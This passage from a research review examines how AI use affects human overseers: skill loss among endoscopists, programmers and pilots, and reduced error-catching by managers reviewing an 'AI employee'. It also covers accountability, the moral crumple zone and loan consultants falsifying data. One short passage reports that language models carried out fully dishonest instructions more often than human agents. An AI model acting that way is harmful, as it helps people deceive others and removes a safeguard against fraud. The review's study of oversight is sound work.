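| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) |

The five female endoscopists' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the large drops at the best centres may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the fall was uneven, but it would explain the overall fall only if results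 in the first three months had been unusually good.

Two other measures changed less. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (*p* = 0.07), and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes this as difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But it is weaker evidence against deskilling than it seems, because a doctor who was losing skill would probably miss small growths first.

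The results with the AI switched on are harder to explain. The doctors found an adenoma in 186 of 734 examinations (25.3%), compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, although this difference could be chance. A meta-analysis of 20 trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite put the benefit of such software at 8.1 percentage points, which would have raised the original rate to about 36%. If the doctors had lost only their ability to work without the AI, they should have done at least as well with it as they did before it was introduced.

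Something probably lowered detection on both kinds of day, perhaps the patients or the pace of work. The doctors may also have lost some of a skill that the software can't replace, such as handling the camera, since the software can mark only what the camera shows. But three months seems a short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose such a skill.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors who worked without AI in those trials had already been deskilled by using it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

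### Letters and a reply

Three letters about the study drew a reply in December 2025. In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the finding but call it "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

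Budzyń and colleagues did not measure those other skills, so the suggestion is untested. But their results with AI count against it. If doctors had become better at exposing the bowel wall and also had software to spot the growths, they should have found more adenomas than before, and they did not.

Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that the true loss may be larger than the study reported, because its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, growths that look quite different from ordinary adenomas. They also cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the AI was on, and infer that the doctors were waiting for the software's marks instead of searching.

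In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that the effect might be greater for serrated lesions, which take more mental effort to detect. They describe their work as "hypothesis-generating", a much weaker claim than the commentary made for it, and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no deskilling, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the endoscopists found a growth of at least five millimetres.

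| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did detectably worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range rules out a drop as large as the Polish study's main estimate, but not one from 28% to about 23%.

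Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. If unaided performance recovers that easily, reduced effort or changed habits are a more natural explanation than lost skill, although doctors might also quickly relearn a skill by using it every day.

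The experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial may also have had little chance to lose skill. The AI did not improve their detection rate, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, and people are unlikely to lose a skill by working with a tool they ignore. The less experienced group's last phase came an average of about 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning in that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

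A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors kept up their detection rate when working without AI, and the best of them improved. But in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that doctors found invasive cancer in only 0.7% of examinations with AI, compared with 1.8% without it. They suspect the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team answered in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) that the numbers were small (16 cancers against 31) and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for the software to make much difference. They think the two groups of patients probably differed in some unmeasured way. If so, their evidence against deskilling has the same weakness.

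AI has clearly helped in larger programmes. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which the software raised detection for doctors at every skill level. That makes the low Polish detection rate with AI look more like a local problem, but it doesn't show how well the American doctors would do if they stopped using the software.

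Together, these studies don't establish that experienced endoscopists lose a skill by using AI. The Polish result could be a real effect on doctors who alternate between working with and without AI, as many professionals will, but the change in patients and workload would explain it at least as well.

### Programmers learning a library with AI

Researchers can more easily test whether AI stops people from acquiring a skill, because they can pick something that none of the participants know. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, chose Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All of them could use the instructions and search the web. Half, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution if asked.

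Afterwards, all of them took a quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding out why code fails), which Shen and Tamkin chose because people need these skills to supervise AI-written code. The programmers who had used AI averaged about 50%, and the others about 65%. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, but they also report it as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points. The AI group had finished the coding work about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

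The gap was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. Programmers without AI had run into a median of three errors during the tasks, against one for those with AI, and had to work out the causes themselves. The AI group got less practice fixing errors but still had plenty of code to read.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

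| How they used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
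| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, at least as high as the programmers without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn or quicker to understand. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, also cautions that the study doesn't show these habits caused the difference in scores. People who made the extra effort of typing out the AI's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it.

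The experiment measured what people learned in about an hour from a task they had been told to finish quickly and had no need to remember. A programmer who used Trio every day might soon catch up. The experiment also can't show deskilling, because no participant had the skill beforehand.

Stronger evidence shows that the way people use AI affects what they learn. Fan describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned about a thousand high-school students to practice mathematics with one of two AI tutors or without one. Students whose tutor simply answered their questions did 48% better in practice than students with no tutor, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints did even better in practice and did not do detectably worse in the exam.

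AI can also improve learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a single study session without AI raised students' test scores by about one standard deviation, and access to AI added about a quarter of a standard deviation more. Some of the extra gain remained a week later. Yao's (2026) analysis of records from 10,419 competitive programmers, *When the Scaffold Stays On*, is consistent with this. In Fan's summary, signs of reliance on AI predicted smaller skill gains among programmers who used it in place of practice, but not among those who used it to support practice.

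### Surgical trainees and the next generation

Trainees may have no choice about how much practice they get at work. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matt Beane spent two years observing surgical training at five sites, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at 13 more American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so trainees help from the start and gradually take over more of the operation. In robotic surgery, one person at a console can control all the instruments, so trainees mostly watched, and most did not become competent through the approved training.

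A minority did learn, by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery earlier than they were supposed to, practised on simulators and with recordings, and found chances to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision.

With these robots, an expert still performed every operation, but trainees lost practice because the expert no longer needed their help. The robots were not AI systems, but the same thing can happen when a senior programmer gives an agent the simple jobs that used to go to a junior colleague. Fan notes that economists have begun to model this loss of entry-level practice, and that early studies find that firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior staff.

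An organisation could overlook this problem for years because its current overseers learned their trade before AI and may check the AI's work very well. Testing them for deskilling would give no warning. The problem appears when they retire and their replacements have never done the work, a concern Bainbridge reported about automated plants in 1983.

The Norwegian results suggest that AI need not have this effect. Unlike Beane's trainees, who had little to do except watch, the less experienced endoscopists still did every examination themselves. The software highlighted growths they might have missed, and they performed no worse once it was removed.

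### What pilots forget

Airlines had to consider lost practice long before hospitals did, because autopilots had taken over most of the flying. Bainbridge expected operators to lose the fine timing they need to control a process by hand. Later research on pilots suggests that they lose mental skills more than manual ones. Gan and Gan cite a 2014 simulator study by Casner and colleagues, who found that pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to control the aircraft better than the mental skills that manual flight requires, such as knowing where the aircraft is without a map display and working out what to do next. Gan and Gan also cite a 1998 review of skill retention, which found that people lose unused mental skills faster than unused physical ones.

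Physical skills still need some practice. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach to landing than total flying experience. This comparison can't rule out that better pilots choose to fly by hand more often. If practice is the cause, a long career will not by itself preserve the skills of an overseer who no longer does the work.

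The American aviation regulator had already encouraged airlines in 2013 to have pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in manual handling errors. Three years later, government auditors found that the regulator had no good way of knowing how often pilots did so.

Cognitive skills seem to fade faster than manual ones, and this matters for people who oversee AI. A pilot who can hold the aircraft steady but doesn't know where it is cannot safely take over. Most overseers of AI agents need no physical skill, so nearly all the skills they could lose are cognitive. But when they review finished work, they can usually look up what they have forgotten.

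### Doing a task and judging it

To review finished work, an overseer must recognise an error and understand why it matters. To take over, they must also be able to do the work. Some skills may no longer be needed for either task. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because they expect remembering exact commands to matter less as AI tools spread. A programmer who has forgotten those commands may still notice that a refund is missing from a bill.

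People can judge work they can't do themselves. An editor who has read thousands of manuscripts can find the weak chapter in a novel they could not have written, and a retired coach who once swam can spot a fault in a stroke they can no longer swim. These examples don't show how someone would learn to judge without either kind of experience.

Being skilled at a task seems to help people judge it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game and were randomly given either an agent that wrote the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. Beginners with the agent handed in code as accurate as that of more skilled students but understood it less well, so an employer who looked only at the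 finished games could not have told which students were fit to oversee the agent.

The students with the agent also understood their own code much less well than those who had written theirs with the chatbot's help. This is a different problem from losing a general skill, because a good programmer can still be a poor judge of a program they have neither written nor studied. Reading the code more carefully would help.

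These findings show that people who can do the work judge it better, but not that their judgment gets worse after they stop doing it. Reviewing is also practice. The small gap in code reading among Shen and Tamkin's participants suggests that people can maintain a skill they still use while supervising, even as they fail to develop others. But reviewing is poor practice for finding silent defects, because a reviewer who misses one usually never finds out.

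*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports that radiotherapy clinicians whose hospital used AI to plan treatments said they had become worse both at planning by hand and at checking the quality of plans. These are personal accounts without measurements. A study could provide firmer evidence by following professionals who have handed a task to AI and regularly testing how well they do it unaided and how well they find planted errors in finished work. If they became worse at the task but not at finding errors, an organisation could accept the decline, as long as nobody would ever need to take over from the AI.

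In Gan and Gan's mathematical model, an organisation uses an automated checker alongside its own staff and decides how much to spend on keeping them in practice. Staff and checker together find 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the worst. But the better the checker, the less the staff's skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation with the best checker stops paying for practice. When the checker first fails, that organisation's staff find only 21.5% of errors, while staff at the organisation with the worst checker still find 75.0%.

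These percentages come from an illustration with assumed values, so they are not a forecast for any workplace. The organisation in the model foresees the loss of skill and accepts it because keeping staff in practice would cost more than it saves. Its total costs are still lower than they would be with a worse checker. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors can do during a failure.

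Retraining staff after the failure begins would be too late to prevent the first errors. Suppose training takes four months to have any effect and staff lose 10% of their skill each month in the meantime. Their skill would have to start about 37% above the minimum to stay above it until the training takes effect.

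## Responsibility for work done by an AI "employee"

An overseer's skill helps only if they think finding errors is their job. The fourth premise of the erosion argument is that people feel less responsible for an AI's work when their organisation treats the AI as a colleague. The main evidence is the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, which the press has reported widely and often inaccurately.

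### Felt, assigned and legal responsibility

Suppose a finance manager signs an approval memo that an AI agent drafted, and the money goes to the wrong company. Felt responsibility is how much the manager sees the mistake as their own. Assigned responsibility falls on whoever is answerable under the organisation's rules, which here is the manager, because they signed. Legal liability determines who must pay compensation or face a penalty, and that may be the manager's employer.

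An organisation's policy can make a person responsible for an AI's work, but that person may not feel responsible. One manager told Wiles and colleagues that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Courts have been less forgiving. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after the chatbot on its website misinformed a passenger about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Individual professionals can face penalties too. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) mentions two lawyers who were fined for citing court cases that an AI had made up.

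A manager can discipline a human subordinate, retrain them or withhold a bonus, so the subordinate has a reason to check their work before handing it in. A company can rewrite an agent's instructions or replace the agent, which may prevent the next mistake, but the agent has no pay or career to lose. Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group, one of Wiles's co-authors, makes this point in Rogelberg's Fortune article *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) and concludes that some human has to be responsible. People may blame the AI, but only people and organisations can bear the consequences, a mismatch that Wiles and colleagues call an "accountability wedge".

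### Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task when working with others than when working alone. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins had people shout as loudly as they could while wearing blindfolds and headphones. People made 82% as much noise as they did alone when they believed one other person was shouting with them, and 74% when they believed five others were. In later experiments, the loafing disappeared when people thought the researchers could measure each person's noise separately.

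Diffusion of responsibility means that each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. Darley and Latané demonstrated it in 1968 by letting students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85% of the students who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could.

Social loafing and diffusion of responsibility could both happen with an AI colleague. A manager is loafing if they read an agent's report less closely because the agent has already checked it. Responsibility has diffused if an agent warns three managers about an invoice and each assumes that another will deal with it. Both can happen even if the AI doesn't feel responsible, as long as the people treat it as sharing the work.

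*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) looked for social loafing in people working with a robot. The researchers asked 42 people to search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The other half believed a robot had already inspected the boards, and could see which defects it had marked. The images were blurred except where a participant moved the mouse, so the researchers could record which areas each person had inspected. Of the five defects the robot missed, people working with it found an average of 3.3, while people working alone found 4.2.

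Both groups searched almost all of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high. The people with the robot had apparently looked at defects without noticing them, as the radiologists in Taib and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment may have done. An employer could not have detected this by tracking their mouse movements.

The low-prevalence effect, rather than loafing, could explain at least some of the difference. The robot had marked most of the defects, so people working with it seldom had an unmarked one to find, while people working alone came across defects regularly. The experiment also had no group that followed a human inspector, so it can't show whether people treat a robot teammate differently from a human one.

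### The AI-employee experiment

Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with a human one. In the first session, 1,261 managers in human resources and finance answered questions about themselves and their organisations, including whether AI agents appeared on their organisation charts. They also checked a short document for errors as a measure of their ability. About a week later, 857 returned for the main task. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813.

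Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as possible of five documents with planted errors. These were job descriptions for the human-resources managers and budget documents for the finance managers. Chance decided which of three introductions each manager read:

- The manager had used an AI tool to draft the documents.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee, had drafted them. ALEX-3 had joined the manager's team six months earlier as a direct report and was on the department's organisation chart.
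- Alex, a human employee, had drafted them. Alex had also joined six months earlier as a direct report and was on the chart.

The documents were the same in all three groups, so any difference in the reviews had to come from the label or from chance.

The main measure of accuracy, the F1 score, combines the catch rate with the share of a manager's flags that were right. If documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten passages, seven of them correctly, the catch rate is 35% and the share of correct flags is 70%. The score is

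2 × 0.35 × 0.70 ÷ (0.35 + 0.70) = 0.47

On average, the label did not significantly affect any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work scored 0.48 and caught 41% of the errors, and those who saw the AI-employee label did almost exactly as well. The margin of error does not rule out a drop of up to about four points in the average score. Managers missed more than half of the errors under either label, which is a bigger problem than any effect of the label.

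The results were different for managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. The table uses the detailed results in the March 2026 draft to show the effect, in percentage points, of the AI-employee label compared with the AI-tool label. The last column gives the level with the AI-tool label in organisations that list agents.

| | All managers | No agents on chart | Agents on chart | Level with AI-tool label |
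|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (out of 100) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 | 44 |
| Catch rate | −0.4 | +1.5 | −7.1 | 37 |
| Requests for further review | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 | 50 |
| Responsibility given to self | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 | 51 |
| Responsibility given to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 | 19 |

These results changed little in later versions of the paper. In the version published in July 2026, the AI-employee label lowered error detection by about 16% in organisations with agents on their charts, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. In a newer version, which the blogger Ragnar Heil summarised in November, the fall was 17%. Requests for review still rose by 22 points (44%), and the shifts in responsibility were still about nine and eight points.

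Managers in these organisations also raised more false alarms when they saw the AI-employee label. The share of their flags that was correct was nearly eight percentage points lower than with the AI-tool label. Flagging less would lead managers to miss more errors, but it would not by itself explain the extra false alarms, so they may have been reading less carefully.

Wiles gave a possible explanation in The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Managers may not see finding an AI employee's mistakes as their job, because they can blame the technology team or the executives who wanted AI employees. Managers could also check less without being careless, like the workers in Huang and colleagues' model, because they would bear less of the loss. If checking is worthwhile for the organisation once the AI's error rate passes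 1.25%, a manager who bears the full cost of checking but only 51% of the loss would need an error rate above about 2.5% to find it worthwhile. If the manager's share of the loss fell to 42%, as managers' ratings of their own responsibility did, the threshold would rise to about 3%.

### Asking for a second review

Nearly every manager wanted a second reviewer when asking carried no penalty, so the researchers added rewards and penalties. Managers gained three reward tickets if they asked for another review after catching fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they asked after catching more than half. The 22-point rise comes from this version of the question.

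The average manager caught well under half of the errors, so asking for help was often the right choice under the study's rules, although Wiles told HCAMag that managers were "kicking it down the road". In organisations that list AI agents on their org charts, managers made the choice that the rules rewarded about 17 points more often when the AI was labelled an employee than when it was labelled a tool. They may not have known that they had missed more errors, since their confidence in signing off did not change detectably.

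The extra reviews might have made up for the weaker first review. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors. With the AI-tool label, managers miss 63% of errors and half of the managers ask for a second review, so about 51% of errors remain. With the AI-employee label, managers miss 70% of errors but 72% of the managers ask for a second review, so about 51% of errors remain again. The organisation would, however, have to pay for 22 more reviews per hundred managers with the AI-employee label.

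A real second reviewer could do worse than this, because the remaining errors may be harder to find and someone who knows that a manager has already read the document may put in less effort. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any second reviews, so the experiment does not show whether more errors would have reached the finished documents.

### What a subgroup effect can show

Managers reported whether their organisation's chart included agents before they saw a randomly assigned label. Comparing the labels among managers whose charts included agents is therefore fair. The comparison can show that these managers responded to the label, but not that having agents on the chart caused them to respond.

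Organisations choose whether to put AI agents on their organisation charts, and those that do are larger and more often in technology or finance. Wiles and colleagues tested company size, the technology industry and managers' daily use of AI, and none produced the same pattern. But these organisations could differ in other ways, for example by already having looser habits of review. To test the effect of the chart itself, a company would have to add agents to the charts of randomly chosen teams and see whether those teams' managers caught fewer errors than other managers.

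The subgroup was also small. If it made up the same 23% of the final sample as of the survey, it contained about 190 managers, or a little over 60 for each label. The estimates are therefore imprecise:

| Gap between the label's effects in the two kinds of organisation | Estimate | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 8 points lower | 1 to 16 points lower |
| Requests for further review | 25 points higher | 8 to 42 points higher |
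| Responsibility given to self | 10 points lower | 20 points lower to no difference |

Searching several subgroups makes a false positive more likely. The March draft divides managers by organisation chart, AI use, industry and company size. If the label had no effect on anyone, four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would still have about a 19% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference. A strict correction multiplies each *p*-value by four. After this correction, the result for requests is still significant (*p* is about 0.02), but the result for accuracy is not (*p* is about 0.12). Heil also notes that the organisation chart was not the main subgroup the researchers had registered in advance.

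The results for the human employee raise another doubt. Wiles and colleagues reasoned that having AI agents on the organisation chart shouldn't change how managers review a person's work. Yet in organisations with agents on their charts, managers scored five points higher with the human label than with the AI-tool label and asked for further review 14 points less often. In other organisations, the human label made almost no difference. Perhaps managers who work with AI employees take more care over a human subordinate's work. But if this difference is noise, chance can produce gaps between the two kinds of organisation nearly as large as the gap in accuracy scores for the AI employee.

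The results make it fairly likely that some managers pass on more of an AI employee's work for others to check. The evidence that these managers catch fewer errors is weaker, and the experiment should be repeated with this subgroup as its main focus and several times as many managers in it.

### The 16%, the 18% and the press

Three of the researchers and a colleague gave a larger figure than the paper's 16% in a Harvard Business Review article. According to BCG's summary of the article, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues' *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, managers identified 18% fewer errors when the work came from an AI employee.

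The two figures probably measure different things. In the March draft, the accuracy score in organisations with agents on their charts fell by 6.9 points from 44, a 16% drop. The catch rate fell by 7.1 points from 37, a drop of about 19%. "Fewer errors" describes the catch rate, so the 18% is probably the drop in the catch rate from a slightly different version of the analysis. Either way, the fall was about seven points, and these managers would catch about 30 out of 100 planted errors instead of 37.

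More seriously, BCG's summary presents the 18% as a finding about managers in general, without mentioning that it comes from the subgroup. O'Donnell (2026) does the same in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, an article for MIT Technology Review, and also reports that participants were 44% more likely to pass work on for further review. That figure is the subgroup's rise from 50% to 72%. For all managers, the change was under three points and could easily be chance. The headline of Rogelberg's article goes further, claiming that AI employees are making human workers "sloppier and lazier".

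The Star, HCAMag and Krass all explain that the label made little difference to most managers. Krass describes the 16% as a fall in "monitoring intensity", but the experiment measured how accurately managers reviewed the documents. The circuit-board experiment shows that people can search just as much and find less.

### Making overseers accountable

If overseers check less when they feel less responsible, making them answer for the result should help. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested this using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Participants who were told they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission than those who did not expect to account for anything.

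The same researchers had less success with professionals. In a 1998 flight-simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling airline pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This feeling was not randomly assigned, so more careful pilots may simply have been more likely to report it. Still, the results fit the idea that feeling responsible affects checking, and that telling people they are accountable does little to change that feeling. The announcement may have had little effect because pilots already know that they answer for the flight.

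More recently, Le and Kunz ran six experiments with 1,370 participants in total, including one with 160 service employees from various industries. People who were less accountable for monitoring an AI's output were more likely to confirm incorrect output. Le and Kunz attribute this to complacency, which they define more narrowly than most researchers, as intentionally neglecting to check. The effect of low accountability was stronger when tasks were complex or workloads were heavy.

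Two of their other results concern how an employer organises work. When people's tasks depended heavily on one another's, complacency did more to reduce their willingness to check the AI, as diffusion of responsibility would predict. When people had to answer for the outcome of their work, complacency led to fewer errors of commission. But willingness to check is an intention that people may not act on.

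These findings help explain an apparent disagreement in Harvard Business Review. Two months before Kropp spoke to Fortune about the dangers of AI employees, *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents* (Fuller, 2026) advised leaders to treat agents more like employees by giving them defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations, while keeping humans responsible. Kropp told Rogelberg that he was not telling companies to keep AI off their org charts or to stop naming it. Both want a named person to answer for each agent's work. They differ mainly over whether calling agents employees makes that easier or harder, and the experiment's results are too uncertain to settle the question.

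### Dishonesty when people delegate to AI

People may also use an AI to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers, so they could gain by lying.

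About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they could instead set the machine a general goal, anywhere from maximum accuracy to maximum profit. Choosing profit let them get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie.

In other studies, people wrote instructions for human agents or language models, and they did not consistently ask the models to cheat more often than they asked the humans. But the models, which are now out of date, were much more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. A human subordinate may refuse to falsify a report, and a manager who delegates to an AI system can lose that safeguard.

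This research is sometimes cited alongside work on complacency, but it concerns a different failing. Dishonest delegators decide what they want before the work starts and profit from the false result, whereas careless reviewers come in afterwards, usually want the result to be right, and gain only the time they save. Someone who would never ask an agent to falsify an invoice might still overlook a false one. Asking managers to check more carefully would not stop those who already know what is wrong with the figures.

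A manager's failure to check an AI agent's work can be deliberate. A sales director might tell an agent to reach a quarterly target "whatever it takes" and then approve its emails to customers without reading them. If the emails contain false promises, the director can say that they never asked for any. Their approval records would look the same as those of an honest colleague who was too busy to read the emails.

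### The moral crumple zone

An organisation can also hold an overseer responsible for too much. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this danger the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

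One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators made mistakes while working with misleading information from a control room that other people had designed.

It can be hard to tell how much blame an operator deserves. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and that Uber supervised its drivers poorly and had no adequate measures against automation complacency. Prosecutors decided that the company was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.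 She deserved some blame because she could have watched the road, but Uber had given her a kind of monitoring job that people were known to do badly.

A manager can feel too little responsibility for an AI agent's work and still receive too much of the blame for its mistakes. In an organisation where people say that the agent made the mistake, a manager may come to see its errors as someone else's problem. But the manager still signs the agent's memos, so an investigator will probably start with the manager after a costly mistake.

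Whether it is fair to blame the manager depends on what the manager could have done. The managers in the AI-employee experiment had four minutes per document if they reviewed all five, and they missed most of the errors. Someone who has to approve 300 memos in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each. Making this person fully responsible might lead them to read a little faster or more carefully, but it can't give them time to check the work. If the company won't reduce the number of memos or add reviewers, it has chosen how many errors will get through and should be held responsible for that choice.

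## Professional identity and commitment to standards

A company that gives managers enough time to check an AI agent's memos still has to trust them to spend it checking. It could pay someone to check the managers' work, but then it would have to trust that person. Eventually there is someone whose work nobody inspects, and how well they do it depends largely on what they expect of themselves. A silent defect may take months to be discovered, and until then an overseer who only skimmed the work can look as careful as one who read it.

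### How professions hold standards in place

Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) explain in *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* that people who go through a long professional education come to define themselves by the goals, values and norms of their work. They acquire a professional identity, a sense of what their occupation is and what makes them good at it. A radiologist with a strong professional identity would be ashamed to skip half an image, even if nobody found out.

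Professionals also care what their colleagues think. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, 2025) found that accountability to the team worked like a social contract among software engineers. Pride also mattered, and one engineer spoke of "doing the right thing" and wanted recognition for his standards. When a language model reviewed the code instead of a colleague, the engineers still felt accountable, but only to their own standards. Review by colleagues also spreads knowledge and gives a team a shared sense of ownership. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) warns that teams could lose these benefits when a language model writes the code.

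AI can remove the judgement of colleagues, so that people's standards depend more on pride in their work. But it may also take over the tasks they were proud of.

### Defending standards or withdrawing

Psychologists define an identity threat as an experience that a person takes as a sign of harm to the value or meaning of their identity, or to their ability to live up to it. There are two opposite predictions about how professionals who feel this threat will oversee an AI system. They may defend their standards by checking the AI's work more closely, partly to show that they are still needed, and so catch more of its errors. Or they may withdraw, treating the checking as someone else's chore, and catch fewer errors.

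People can also protect their status without upholding any standard. A doctor who rejects everything an AI suggests will never accept a wrong answer from it, but will also reject all its right ones. To distinguish this from careful scrutiny, researchers have to record how people respond to both right and wrong advice.

### Loan consultants who lost the decision

Strich and colleagues studied a large bank where consultants used to decide whether to grant small loans. In 2017, an AI system that the researchers call CleverLoan took over those decisions for loans of up to $100,000. Consultants entered the customer's details and passed on its decision, which they could not overrule. During 2019, the researchers interviewed 39 consultants, 14 of the bank's managers and 11 people at the company that supplied the system.

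Consultants who had done the job before CleverLoan mostly saw the system as a threat. They had thought of themselves as "creative artists" and "problem solvers", and now felt like data entry assistants. Some put their effort into work that the system affected less, such as selling savings plans or helping customers reorganise their debts. They also stressed their differences from newer colleagues, who they said would be helpless if the system went offline.

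Some consultants falsified data. One described changing a customer's time living in Germany from one year to two, which could turn a rejection into an approval because the system did not necessarily verify the figure. Another remark suggested that consultants did this for customers who seemed nice, and perhaps to regain some of their old power. The supplier used software to detect such changes. Its former chief executive said the supplier usually let isolated cases pass but acted when they clustered in one branch.

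These consultants were defending their right to decide rather than the quality of the decisions, although they appeared to be standing up to the system for their customers. The bank had blamed its high default rate on consultants' inconsistent judgements, and defaults fell after the system took over. Loans that consultants obtained by deceiving the system were probably worse on average, although the study did not follow them up.

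Most of the newcomers came from jobs such as service desk work, and CleverLoan gave them a more prestigious occupation. They followed its instructions and referred disappointed customers to its decision. One said that because the system decides, "you can't actually make mistakes". A manager in the AI-employee experiment said something similar. This behavior fits the withdrawal prediction, but the newcomers felt that the system had raised their status, so people can evidently leave responsibility to an AI without feeling threatened by it.

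Newcomers also liked being able to ask the supplier questions by live chat, because their colleagues would not find out what they didn't know. That spared them embarrassment but gave experienced colleagues fewer chances to correct them.

The consultants were not full overseers, because they had no legitimate way to respond to a decision they thought was wrong. If the bank had let them send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, some might have done so instead of inventing data.

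### Threatened doctors and medical students

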